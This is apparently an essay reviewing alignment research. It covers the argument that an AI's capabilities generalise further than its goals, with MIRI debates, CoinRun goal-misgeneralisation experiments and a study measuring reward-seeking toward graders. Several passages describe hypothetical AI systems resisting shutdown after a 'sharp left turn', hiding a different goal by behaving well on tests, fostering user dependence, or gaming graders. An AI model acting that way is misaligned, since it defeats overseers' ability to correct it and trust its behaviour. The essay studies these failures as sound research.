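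| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| The same, plus reward inside the world model (Dreamer 4) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Most of the improvement in obtaining the iron pickaxe came from the world model, before any reward training. Reward training made little difference on easy tasks and more on hard ones, and the agent obtained diamonds only after this training. The recordings showed people trying to make progress in the game, so the agent had already learned some of their goals by imitating them.

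Dreamer 4 receives its current goal as a choice among 20 tasks, which takes only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, to specify. But a reward network had to learn from the recordings what counts as success at each task. The researchers also gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading to a diamond, beginning with 10 logs and 20 planks, and left the automatic discovery of such intermediate goals to future work.

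The design also keeps the goal from distorting the world model, since the chosen task can affect predictions only through the agent's actions. The researchers used recordings of successful play to train imitation but not video prediction, because a model that sees too many successes makes optimistic forecasts. Step 2 of the argument, which attributes the world model to prediction and goals to reward, fits this agent fairly well because the researchers designed it that way.

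**Robots.** V-JEPA 2 learned from video, had no reward network, and was given its goals as photographs. Besides the simple reaching tests, Assran and colleagues had it handle objects in the same two laboratories. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. When it had to pick up the object and put it elsewhere, it succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 65% with the box. On that task Octo, a robot model that had learned by imitation from over a million recorded movements, succeeded 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box, even after further training on the dataset that supplied V-JEPA 2's robot recordings.

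V-JEPA 2 had trouble with long tasks because its prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. It was also sensitive to the position of the camera, which the researchers adjusted by hand. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a later system of this type, a single model that learns to predict the next state and generate actions at the same time. Compared with earlier models of the same family, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long ones.

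A world model trained before the agent is given a goal may still need correcting afterwards. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, errors compound along the paths an agent chooses while practising inside a world model. A fixed model fails most often in situations that the agent reaches only after its behaviour has changed. World-VLA-Loop, a system in the survey, trains robots inside a world model with yes-or-no rewards and trains that model further on the robots' new attempts, so the goal helps determine which parts of the world the model learns accurately.

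### Exploring before there is a goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the question of how much experience an agent would need to be ready for any goal. The agent first explores an environment without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and has to find a nearly optimal way of acting without any further experience.

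The environment has *S* possible states and *A* possible actions, and each episode lasts H steps. For the household robot, a state might be one arrangement of the kitchen. The method of Jin and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns how to get there.
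2. The agent picks at random among the behaviours it has learned, carries them out and records what happens.
3. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, which gives an estimate of the transition probabilities.
4. When someone supplies a reward, the agent calculates what to do from these estimates.

Some states are almost impossible to reach whatever the agent does. The method can ignore them, because they hardly affect the average reward.

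Let ε be the amount by which the agent's average total reward may fall short of the best possible. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, Jin and colleagues proved that H⁵*S*²*A*/ε² episodes of exploration are enough and that no method can do with fewer than H²*S*²*A*/ε². Learning to act well for a single reward known in advance takes about H²*SA*/ε². Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled the exact dependence on H for environments whose rules can change from step to step:

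| What the agent prepares for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One known reward | H³*SA*/ε² |
| Any reward on a limited list | H³*SA*/ε² |
| Any reward whatsoever | H³*S*²*A*/ε² |

Preparing an agent for every possible reward requires learning *S* times as much as preparing it for one, where *S* is the number of possible next states. For a single reward, the agent needs only one number for each action in each state, the average future reward that follows. For any reward, it needs the probabilities of all *S* next states. MuZero's model similarly has less to learn because it only has to predict what matters for the score.

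The limited list needs much less data. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a method whose data requirement grows only with log N, where N is the number of rewards on the list. In base 2, log N is the number of bits needed to pick one reward from the list, so going from a thousand rewards to a million only doubles this factor. If the reward can take any value in any state, the number of meaningfully different rewards grows exponentially with *S*, so its logarithm grows in proportion to *S*. This fits the extra factor in the last row of the table.

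Exploring with a goal can also produce a worse world model. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned from pictures of a simulated arm with two joints. When the data covered the arm's positions evenly, the model's features accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. When the data came from an agent that kept the arm within a narrow range of positions as it pursued a goal, the features never accounted for more than 50%.

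### The size of a goal

These results point to a weakness in the argument from bits. Suppose the kitchen has 100 states and the robot has 4 actions. A complete table of transition probabilities has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state:

100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000.

A table of rewards has an entry for every combination of state and action:

100 × 4 = 400.

The goal gets far fewer bits than the world model, but it also needs far fewer. In an environment with *S* states, the transition table is *S* times as large as the reward table, so the difference grows with the number of states. Step 3 of the argument claims that the part fixed by fewer bits generalises less reliably. That doesn't follow if the goal has received a hundredth as much information as the world model and also needs only a hundredth as much. The argument should compare the information each part has received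 with the information it requires.

Jin and colleagues write that "learning the reward is typically not the statistical barrier" to efficient reinforcement learning. An exploring agent has to try every important action in every important state many times anyway. If it sees the reward each time, it has more than enough experience to learn the rewards.

A game displays its score all the time, but the robot's owner doesn't comment on every movement. If each of the 400 entries is just "good" or "bad" and the entries are independent, the table contains 400 bits. The owner's "good" or silence each evening carries at most one bit, so filling in the table would take more than a year. Meanwhile, the robot could learn the transitions by watching and experimenting, without asking the owner anything.

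The entries in the reward table also have to be right. Jin and colleagues' guarantee holds for any reward, even one an adversary has chosen. If a single wrong entry gives a large reward for putting dirty plates in the cupboard, an agent with an accurate transition table will find a reliable way to put them there. The reward table's small size makes it quicker to learn, but doesn't make a mistake in it less harmful.

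No one knows whether human values would fit into a small table. A list of kitchen arrangements leaves out whether the robot promised to leave the plates alone, or whether a guest has finished eating. If ten such yes-or-no facts matter and can occur in any combination, the 100 states become 102,400 and the reward table grows to 409,600 entries. The transition table is still much larger, but at one bit per evening the owner would need more than 1,100 years to fill in the reward table.

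Real learners use patterns rather than filling in tables one entry at a time. Most transitions are regular, such as a cup moving left when it is pushed left, so a network can learn the pattern without storing every case. Goals can be regular too, because "clean plates are good" determines the value of many entries at once. Human values might take little information to specify if they are similarly regular, or if the right goal is already on a short list of concepts the system has learned. The theorems about limited lists assume that the true reward is on the list, and nobody has shown how to write such a list for human values.

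## The claim that reality corrects beliefs but not goals

LeCun compared prediction with reward to explain how to train capable machines efficiently. The comparison becomes an argument about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend, only when someone adds the claims that goals come from reward (step 2) and that too few bits leave those goals unreliable in new situations (step 3). Researchers at MIRI reached the same conclusion with an argument that does not depend on the amount of information. They argued that the world corrects an AI system's false beliefs but not its wrong goals.

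### One world and many goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published the argument in June 2022 as item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. If the kitchen robot believes that cups float, it predicts the wrong next frame, and training corrects the belief. Training also corrects faults in how the robot forms beliefs from what it sees, because they lead to wrong predictions too. These corrections all lead towards the same beliefs, since there is only one world for the beliefs to match.

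Goals differ from beliefs, according to Yudkowsky, because many different goals fit the same training cases. Suppose that on every evening in training, the robot can clear the table only by washing the plates. A robot whose goal is clean plates and a robot whose goal is bare surfaces will then act the same way and receive the same praise. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality doesn't "hit back" against a goal that works on the training cases but goes wrong on a wider range of cases.

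Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why more feedback may not help. Let "plates" be the hypothesis that the owner is praising clean plates, and "surfaces" the hypothesis that the owner is praising bare surfaces. Then

P(plates | feedback) / P(surfaces | feedback) = [P(plates) / P(surfaces)] × [P(feedback | plates) / P(feedback | surfaces)].

If both hypotheses predict the same feedback, the last factor is 1, and the odds don't change, however much feedback there is. A neural network doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but such feedback still doesn't favour one goal over the other.

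Only an unusual evening can distinguish the two hypotheses, such as one when the water is off and the robot can clear the table only by moving the dirty plates elsewhere. If one evening in a thousand is like this, the chance that the robot encounters none in 1,000 evenings is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance falls to 0.7% after 5,000 evenings, but it stays at 100% if such evenings never happen in training.

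In the same list, Yudkowsky claims that a relatively simple structure explains why intelligent systems work, so training can find it, but that no equally simple structure explains what people want. He also argues that even if developers wrote down exactly the right loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors in training, the trained system need not represent that formula or keep pursuing it in new situations. He and Soares both support this with the example of human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making that their conscious aim.

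Soares, also of MIRI, gave a related argument in 2022. He argued that many different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that those lessons rest on a simple logical structure on which very different systems converge. That structure doesn't determine what a system uses its thinking for, which Soares calls a "free parameter". A route planner, for example, can find the way to the airport or the station equally well, and improving its map doesn't change which one it plans a route to.

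Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulations to pursue objectives that its staff describe in English. It also trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities begin to work far outside its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". OpenMind had also trained the system not to convince itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, and this training still holds because it makes the system's beliefs more accurate. The training to accept shutdown fails, because a system that has been shut down can't achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, and the system is now capable enough to act on this.

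Soares makes a stronger claim than item 21, which is that training leaves some wrong goals uncorrected. In the OpenMind story, greater ability undermines a restriction that had worked. This requires the system to pursue some goal persistently enough that shutdown would interfere with it. A system that answers one question at a time and then stops may not meet this condition.

The slogan that capabilities generalise further than goals is ambiguous. The robot that steers towards bare surfaces may do so flawlessly in every house it enters, so in one sense its goal generalises perfectly. In another sense it fails to generalise, because the robot's goal no longer matches its owner's in new houses. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends only on this second kind of failure, and the result is worse when the robot pursues the wrong goal more reliably.

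### What a count of bits adds

Neither argument relies on how many bits each signal carries, and *AGI Ruin* mentions bits only for other purposes. Its first item uses the halving arithmetic from step 3 to argue that a very intelligent system could learn from less evidence than people need. Applied to goals, this would weaken step 3, since such a system might also work out the intended goal from a few rewards. In item 17, Yudkowsky complains about where the bits go, because developers can shape a system's outward behaviour but don't know how to get any bits into its inner workings in a systematic way. He also anticipates and dismisses the objection that gradient descent, the weight-by-weight adjustment by which networks learn, has "less of an information bottleneck" than natural selection.

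The bandwidth version adds a reason to expect wrong goals even when the feedback can distinguish the candidate goals. If the robot receives one "good" or silence each evening, it takes nearly 14 years to receive 5,000 pieces of feedback. A camera that records 30 frames per second provides 5,000 corrections to the robot's predictions in under three minutes. The robot may therefore never receive enough feedback to distinguish two goals while it is in use, even if more frequent feedback would soon be enough. The bandwidth version also applies to ordinary training today, since it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability.

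The two versions imply different remedies. If scarcity is the problem, commenting on every movement should help a great deal. If Yudkowsky is right, it helps only when a robot that steers towards clean plates would make some of those movements differently from one that steers towards bare surfaces.

### Putting preferences into the training data

Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the asymmetry in an online exchange with the commenter 1a3orn. He began by arguing that faults in reasoning show up everywhere, so one that makes it hard to learn human psychology from data will probably cause trouble in astrophysics and economics too. But caring less about human welfare need not make anyone worse at predicting the stars or the economy, so success at those tasks puts no pressure on a system to care more.

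Bensinger added that a developer who wants an AI to understand the economy only needs to give it good ways of reasoning and some basic knowledge, and the AI can work out the complicated details itself. Nothing similar works for a developer who wants the AI to value one particular complicated state of the economy, because good reasoning doesn't lead to valuing that state over any other.

1a3orn replied that this asymmetry depends on what developers include in training. Suppose half of the training examples and half of the test examples reward the model for doing the right thing. A wrong preference then raises the loss just as a false belief does, and gradient descent corrects both in the same way.

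This is correct as a description of training. The loss function, not physical reality, adjusts a network's weights, and it corrects beliefs about cups only because developers chose to train the network to predict video. So the claim that reality corrects beliefs but not goals, taken literally, is false for any system trained on preference data.

The right answers still come from different sources. The next frame of a video records what happened, while a preference label records a person's judgement, and Yudkowsky notes that people's judgements contain regular, predictable errors. A network that learns to predict the labels perfectly also learns those errors.

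### Bensinger's reply about diamonds

Bensinger answered with the example of an imaginary AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. He accepted that current training methods exert some pressure towards this goal, but gave three reasons why it is weaker than the pressure towards skill.

He began with an AI that behaves the same as one with the intended goal but has a different goal. It might have the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible and believe that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because it has inferred that its programmers want diamonds. Training rewards the two AIs equally. Preference data can't remove the problem as long as they act alike on every example.

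One possible answer is that the AI with the goal of calculating pi has to work out, before each decision, that pursuing diamonds serves that goal. Training that favours fast or simple solutions might eliminate this extra reasoning. But such pressure can also work against good goals. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* describes a hypothetical AI with something like human empathy that spends part of its reasoning on whether solving endless mathematics problems is the best thing it could be doing. This AI would lose to one with a stranger goal that solves the problems without considering that question. Which goals the pressure for efficiency favours is therefore an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between training tasks.

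Bensinger also argued that skills support one another, so whatever makes an AI better at some Atari games tends to make it better at others, but doesn't make it care more about diamonds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, however, that in DeepMind's early agents, learning one Atari game usually interfered with another. This is not a decisive counterexample, because Bensinger said the effect is strongest for harder and more general abilities. But it does suggest that the mutual support comes from broad training and isn't automatic.

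His last point was that an AI with only half of the intended goal has no reason to acquire the rest. If training makes it like carbon atoms, for example, that creates no pressure to like diamonds in particular. But an AI with half of the skills it needs does have a reason to learn the others, because lacking them gets in the way of whatever it is trying to do.

1a3orn disagreed most with this last point, arguing that feedback becomes finer as behaviour improves because the remaining mistakes are smaller and more specific. A model that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will receive a penalty when that case comes up. Similarly, an agent that learns to walk by reward stumbles forward before it walks cleanly. 1a3orn also rejected the idea that all capable systems converge regardless of how they are trained. Systems converge on something only if a particular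 training method pushes them there, and developers control the training method. On this view, not killing everyone when asked for a cure for cancer is the same kind of lesson as not throwing coffee across the kitchen when asked for a cup.

The answer works only if someone supplies the finer feedback. In the case about the Nazis, the pressure to refine the model's honesty comes from the person who wrote the example, because the rough rule "don't lie" doesn't itself produce the exception. Bensinger could accept everything 1a3orn says about training and still hold that a partly learned goal creates no pressure to learn the rest.

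The difference matters most after the preference data run out. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives two examples. In the first, a model has learned from a quirk of its training data that answers to problems with logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. Later it uses such an answer in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The simulation goes wrong, and the model traces the error and stops trusting its habit, without needing a trainer. In the second example, raters have rewarded flattery, so the model has learned to value both seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. If the model notices the desire for dependence, it won't find a failed calculation that shows the desire is a mistake. It may decide to change the desire, but it will judge the change by its other current values.

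As these two examples show, 1a3orn's account fits well while developers are still adding examples and checking the results. The opposing argument is stronger once a system works on its own in situations its developers didn't foresee, because its beliefs are still corrected but its goals may not be. Another participant objected that people also react to wrong goals, for instance by destroying or modifying an AI whose goals threaten them. This does correct goals, but only if people notice them while they can still act. Bensinger pointed out that, in the extreme case, nobody can give an AI a bad mark for destroying the world.

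Newer evidence bears on whether a model that learns part of a goal tends to learn the rest. In 2026, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits, including concern for human welfare, into a model's reinforcement learning. The examples covered fields such as health, law and engineering, and tested the traits under pressure or against competing incentives. The model also improved on dozens of separate tests, including tests of deception, harmful advice and reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the intended task). So in a model that has already learned from human text, good traits seem to strengthen one another to some extent, perhaps because they often occur together in the people the text describes. Bensinger's comparison of carbon with diamonds does not allow for this. But his AI that calculates pi would also pass such tests if it believed that passing them served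 its goal.

### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

Current language models answer most ethical questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI more optimistic. He separated three things that are easy to run together:

- An AI may understand human values, in the sense that it can predict what people will approve of.
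- People may be able to specify human values, in the sense that they have a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- An AI may care about human values, in the sense that they determine what it tries to bring about.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected understanding to be the hard part. He argued that MIRI had expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 had largely provided it. His example of the older worry was a talk by Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares had called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 usually does what people mean by an instruction, and people can also ask it whether a flooded room is a good outcome, though Barnett didn't claim that it cares about the answer.

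Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person will approve of. In his view, getting something into an AI's preferences is a separate and harder problem than getting it into the AI's predictions. He thinks the complexity of human values makes this harder problem worse, because developers have to get something complicated into the preferences by a method that is already unreliable.

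The distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it answers an objection to step 2 of the argument, which traces goals to reward. The objection is that language models give good answers about ethics, so they seem to have learned their values from predicting text. Given the distinction, those answers show only that the world model includes accurate beliefs about people, which a model could have without caring about what they value, as a confidence trickster does.

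Step 3 is not protected in the same way, because a goal could still be a short pointer to something in the world model. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay suggested measuring a goal's complexity by the length of its shortest description for someone who already has the world model. By this measure, a goal whose description would fill a library without the world model might take one line.

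Another participant wrote that one such line could be an instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Someone replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others considered the comparison unfair because a stranger lacks the context and can't keep up with the AI, while a language model inside the system can share the system's knowledge and follow its reasoning as it happens. The model would therefore be a far better adviser than the stranger, but that doesn't explain how to make the system act on the advice.

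Even if the right goal has a short description, a learner that favours simple goals will start out favouring a wrong goal whose description is shorter. Suppose each additional bit of description halves a goal's starting odds. If "what people value" takes 10 bits more to describe than "what raters will approve of", the learner starts out favouring the raters' approval by 1,024 to 1. These starting odds are the first factor on the right-hand side of Bayes' rule, and feedback that fits both goals equally well never changes them. Real networks don't follow so exact a rule, and nobody has measured these description lengths in one.

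Some critics doubt that the distinction between knowing and caring describes present systems. One participant asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them, and what observation would disprove the claim. If training against flattery makes a model flatter people less in many settings, that may be evidence of control over what motivates the model. The commenter VojtaKovarik gave a partial answer, accepting that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense. VojtaKovarik still questions whether more powerful models will care robustly, which requires that they have no competing goals, don't slide into maximising approval, and continue to care when they pursue a task with much more effort and for much longer.

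*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one. The essay also argues that uncertainty is easier to handle in goals than in skills, since a system that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, but there is no equally simple rule for building a bridge. These points support the view that a system can recognise far more good outcomes than it can bring about. They don't show that it will act on this judgement, and the essay acknowledges uncertainty about how developers would instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error.

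### What would separate the two sides

Steven Byrnes compares the two positions in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) and traces much of the disagreement to how independently the AI works. The optimists' case is strong if the AI is robustly motivated to help. A person can oppose the creation of a terrible new plague without knowing how to make one, and an AI that has learned this preference can apply it to methods nobody has invented yet. The pessimists question whether the motivation will survive once an AI repeatedly develops new ideas, selects the ones that work and builds on them. The AI can keep testing whether its ideas are true through experiments and logical consistency, but it has no comparable test of whether its aims are good, and each round gives it options that its training never covered. If people take part in every round, they can give feedback on the new options as they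 appear. Byrnes doubts that people will be this involved, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

Good answers to moral questions can't settle the matter, because both sides expect AI systems to give them. Soares said this in advance so that he wouldn't later be accused of ignoring good news. He said he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence contradicted his model, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of ability without their alignment breaking. The second is a weak test, because he didn't specify the thresholds and only expected to recognise them. He also conceded that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the available warning signs have already appeared.

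VojtaKovarik proposed something easier to check: a language model that, without separate input and output filters, nobody can talk into breaking its rules. Success would show that the model's restraint holds against people who search for exceptions, but not whether it holds when the model's own plans give it a reason to search for them.

Developers could test these arguments more directly. They could train a model on preferences, then train it for a long time on difficult tasks that contain no preference data, and test both its skills and its goals on unfamiliar problems. It would support 1a3orn's position if the goals held up as the skills improved, and Soares's if the goals failed first. Developers could also vary the feedback. If ten times as much of the same feedback made goals carry over better, scarcity of feedback would be an important part of the problem. If the same amount of feedback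 worked much better once it included cases where the candidate goals would lead to different actions, Yudkowsky's explanation would fit better.

None of these tests can detect Bensinger's AI that calculates pi as long as it has a reason to behave well in them. Detecting it would require either a method for reading a goal from a network's internal features or a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions and the AI has no reason to hide which one it has. Researchers can create such situations for small game-playing agents by training them on levels where two goals lead to the same actions, then moving them to levels where the goals lead to different ones.

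## CoinRun and rewards that cannot tell two goals apart

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never played. A program generates an unlimited supply of levels. In each one, the character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to collect a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle or reaching the limit of 1,000 time steps ends the level.

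*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun to give the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, a failure that safety researchers had discussed since at least 2016. An agent that fails in this way keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with only the screen's pixels as input. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else affected the score. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end beside a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

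The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, where it earned nothing.

Counting collected coins understates this failure, because an agent that runs right often touches the coin by accident. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. This small advantage may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

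An agent that misses the coin could simply be confused. To rule this out, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent pursues some goal, and the other is that it reacts by fixed rules to whatever is in front of it, which makes it a "device" in their terms. They define goal misgeneralisation as a low reward in the new environment combined with

*p*_agent(τ) > *p*_device(τ).

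On paths constructed in a small grid, the test gave the goal explanation a probability of over 99.9% when the path led to the goal's old location, and about 7% when the path wandered at random until it met a familiar route. The test requires too much computation for a game like CoinRun, where the evidence for a wrong goal is how competently the agent runs to the end.

### One reward for both skill and goal

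According to step 2 of the argument, world models come from prediction and goals come from reward. The CoinRun agent had no prediction task. It learned both how to jump and where to go from the same 10-point reward, so the signal that taught its skills was no denser than the one that taught its goal.

Variety in the training levels explains the result better. The obstacles differed across 100,000 levels, so an agent that had memorised one sequence of jumps would have died in most of them. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that aimed for that end instead of the coin lost no reward. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a condition for goal misgeneralisation, because without it an agent doesn't learn robust skills and fails in new levels whatever its goal is.

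The test also challenged the agent's goal more than its skills, because the researchers moved the coin but kept the same controls and the same kinds of enemies and obstacles. CoinRun shows that an agent's goal can fail to generalize even when its skills do, but it doesn't show that skills would still hold up better if the obstacles changed as much as the coin's position did.

### The missing bit

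Picking one goal out of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits. If the candidates in CoinRun are reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, then *N* = 2 and the agent needs one bit. The information that a reward R provides about the intended goal G is

I(G; R) = H(R) − H(R | G).

Here H(R) is the uncertainty about the reward, and H(R | G) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the goal.

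Suppose that at some point in training the agent survives half of its levels. Each reward then has one bit of entropy, so H(R) = 1. Someone who knew the intended goal would be just as unsure whether the agent would survive, so H(R | G) is also 1, and the reward provides no information about the goal. It only provides information about whether the agent's jumps worked. Since no level lasts more than 1,000 steps, 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 attempts, and the rewards from all of them together provide zero bits about the goal.

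Suppose the coin lies halfway through a level and the agent touches it. The agent gets 10 points if the intended goal is the coin and nothing if the goal is the end of the level. H(R) is still 1, but H(R | G) is 0, so this one attempt provides the missing bit of information about the goal. An agent that jumps over the coin and gets nothing at the end of the level could also conclude that the goal is the coin.

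Scarce reward is a different problem from uninformative reward. The household robot's owner says "good" at most once an evening, so the feedback is scarce, and commenting more often would help. CoinRun's reward was uninformative because both goals would have earned the same points in every training level. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, as in Yudkowsky's argument about goals that fit all the same training cases.

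### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin in the test, and doing it in more levels reduced this further.

Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000. An ideal learner would need only one of these, and would have a 99% chance of meeting one within its first 228 levels (0.98²²⁸ ≈ 0.01). The real agent probably played these levels at least 4,000 times in total, if it played all levels equally often. The experiment doesn't show how many of those attempts it needed.

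An agent with the wrong goal lost very little reward in this training. Going by the baseline in *CoinRun*, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 44.5% of the levels where the coin has moved. If those are 2% of all levels, the agent loses reward in about 0.9% of its attempts. This small loss was enough to change the agent's goal, which is encouraging for developers who can find the situations in which two goals lead to different behavior.

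They may not need to cover every such situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and then placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The resulting agent also found coins in the rest of the level, where it had never seen one in training.

### How real learners differ from the ideal

An ideal learner would drop a goal as soon as the evidence ruled it out, but reinforcement learning only makes rewarded actions more likely. If the agent accidentally touches a coin that has been moved while it is running right, the 10-point reward also strengthens its habit of running right.

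Langosco and colleagues saw such a habit persist in a maze game that rewarded a mouse for reaching a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the cheese within larger and larger regions around the corner during training. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but to their surprise it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

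A wrong goal can also be a stage that the agent passes through. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained to reach cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of training episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top left, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Its regret, the reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour, fell in steps as a measure of its complexity rose. More training corrected the goal because the cheese was outside the corner in most episodes, so an agent heading for the corner could miss it. If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have kept the wrong goal.

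When the training data can't distinguish the candidate goals, the learner's biases determine which one it learns. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that far more predictors fit a finite set of training data than are accurate beyond it, and that neural networks favour the simple ones. It cites an image classifier that had learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them. Langosco and colleagues found a similar bias when they trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

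Sparse rewards may influence which goal an agent learns, as well as how long learning takes. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collected keys and earned a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest this may be partly because keys turned up more often than rewards, which made them easier to learn from.

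The CoinRun agent's value function learned another wrong goal from the same reward. It gave the highest values to screens near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place its value function rated highest. The reward therefore fits three candidate goals (the coin, the wall and running right), and choosing among them takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A reward for touching a coin in the middle of a level would supply all 1.6 bits, because only the coin goal fits that reward.

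### Hints in place of a wall

Language models can learn similar shortcuts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) trained a small language model, with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer. The hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. Following the hint is like running right in CoinRun, and finding the correct answer is like reaching the coin.

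After training with hints that were correct at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Each run used 1,600 questions, so when half the hints were right, about 800 questions had a wrong hint. The reward distinguished the two goals on every one of those questions, and an ideal learner would have needed only one of them to tell the goals apart.

Soubki and colleagues explain the result with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that someone can read off from the model's answers, the change in its average level *T* in one training step is

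Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*).

Here *s* is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. A trait spreads whenever the answers that show it gain probability on average, even if the reward is for something else. A model that can't do the sums and guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. It doubles its reward by following hints that are right half the time.

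This also means the experiment is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than CoinRun is. The CoinRun agent could have reached most of the coins it ran past. A model whose goal is to answer correctly but that can't calculate the answer should also follow a hint that is usually right. Informative rewards may fail to teach a goal if the system can't yet achieve it.

### Users and graders

During training, an automated process called a grader scores a language model's answers. The model could learn the intended goal of doing what users and developers want, or a more general goal of doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both goals produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

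Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate these goals. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In place of moving a coin, they changed those beliefs:

1. A language model wrote thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In these, the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite style.
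2. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model under test on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers compared how often each used a given style.

If R(grader *f*, users not-*f*) is how often the model uses style *f* after reading that the grader likes it and users don't, the basic measure is

R(grader *f*, users not-*f*) − R(grader not-*f*, users *f*).

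A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test there. To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a different known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

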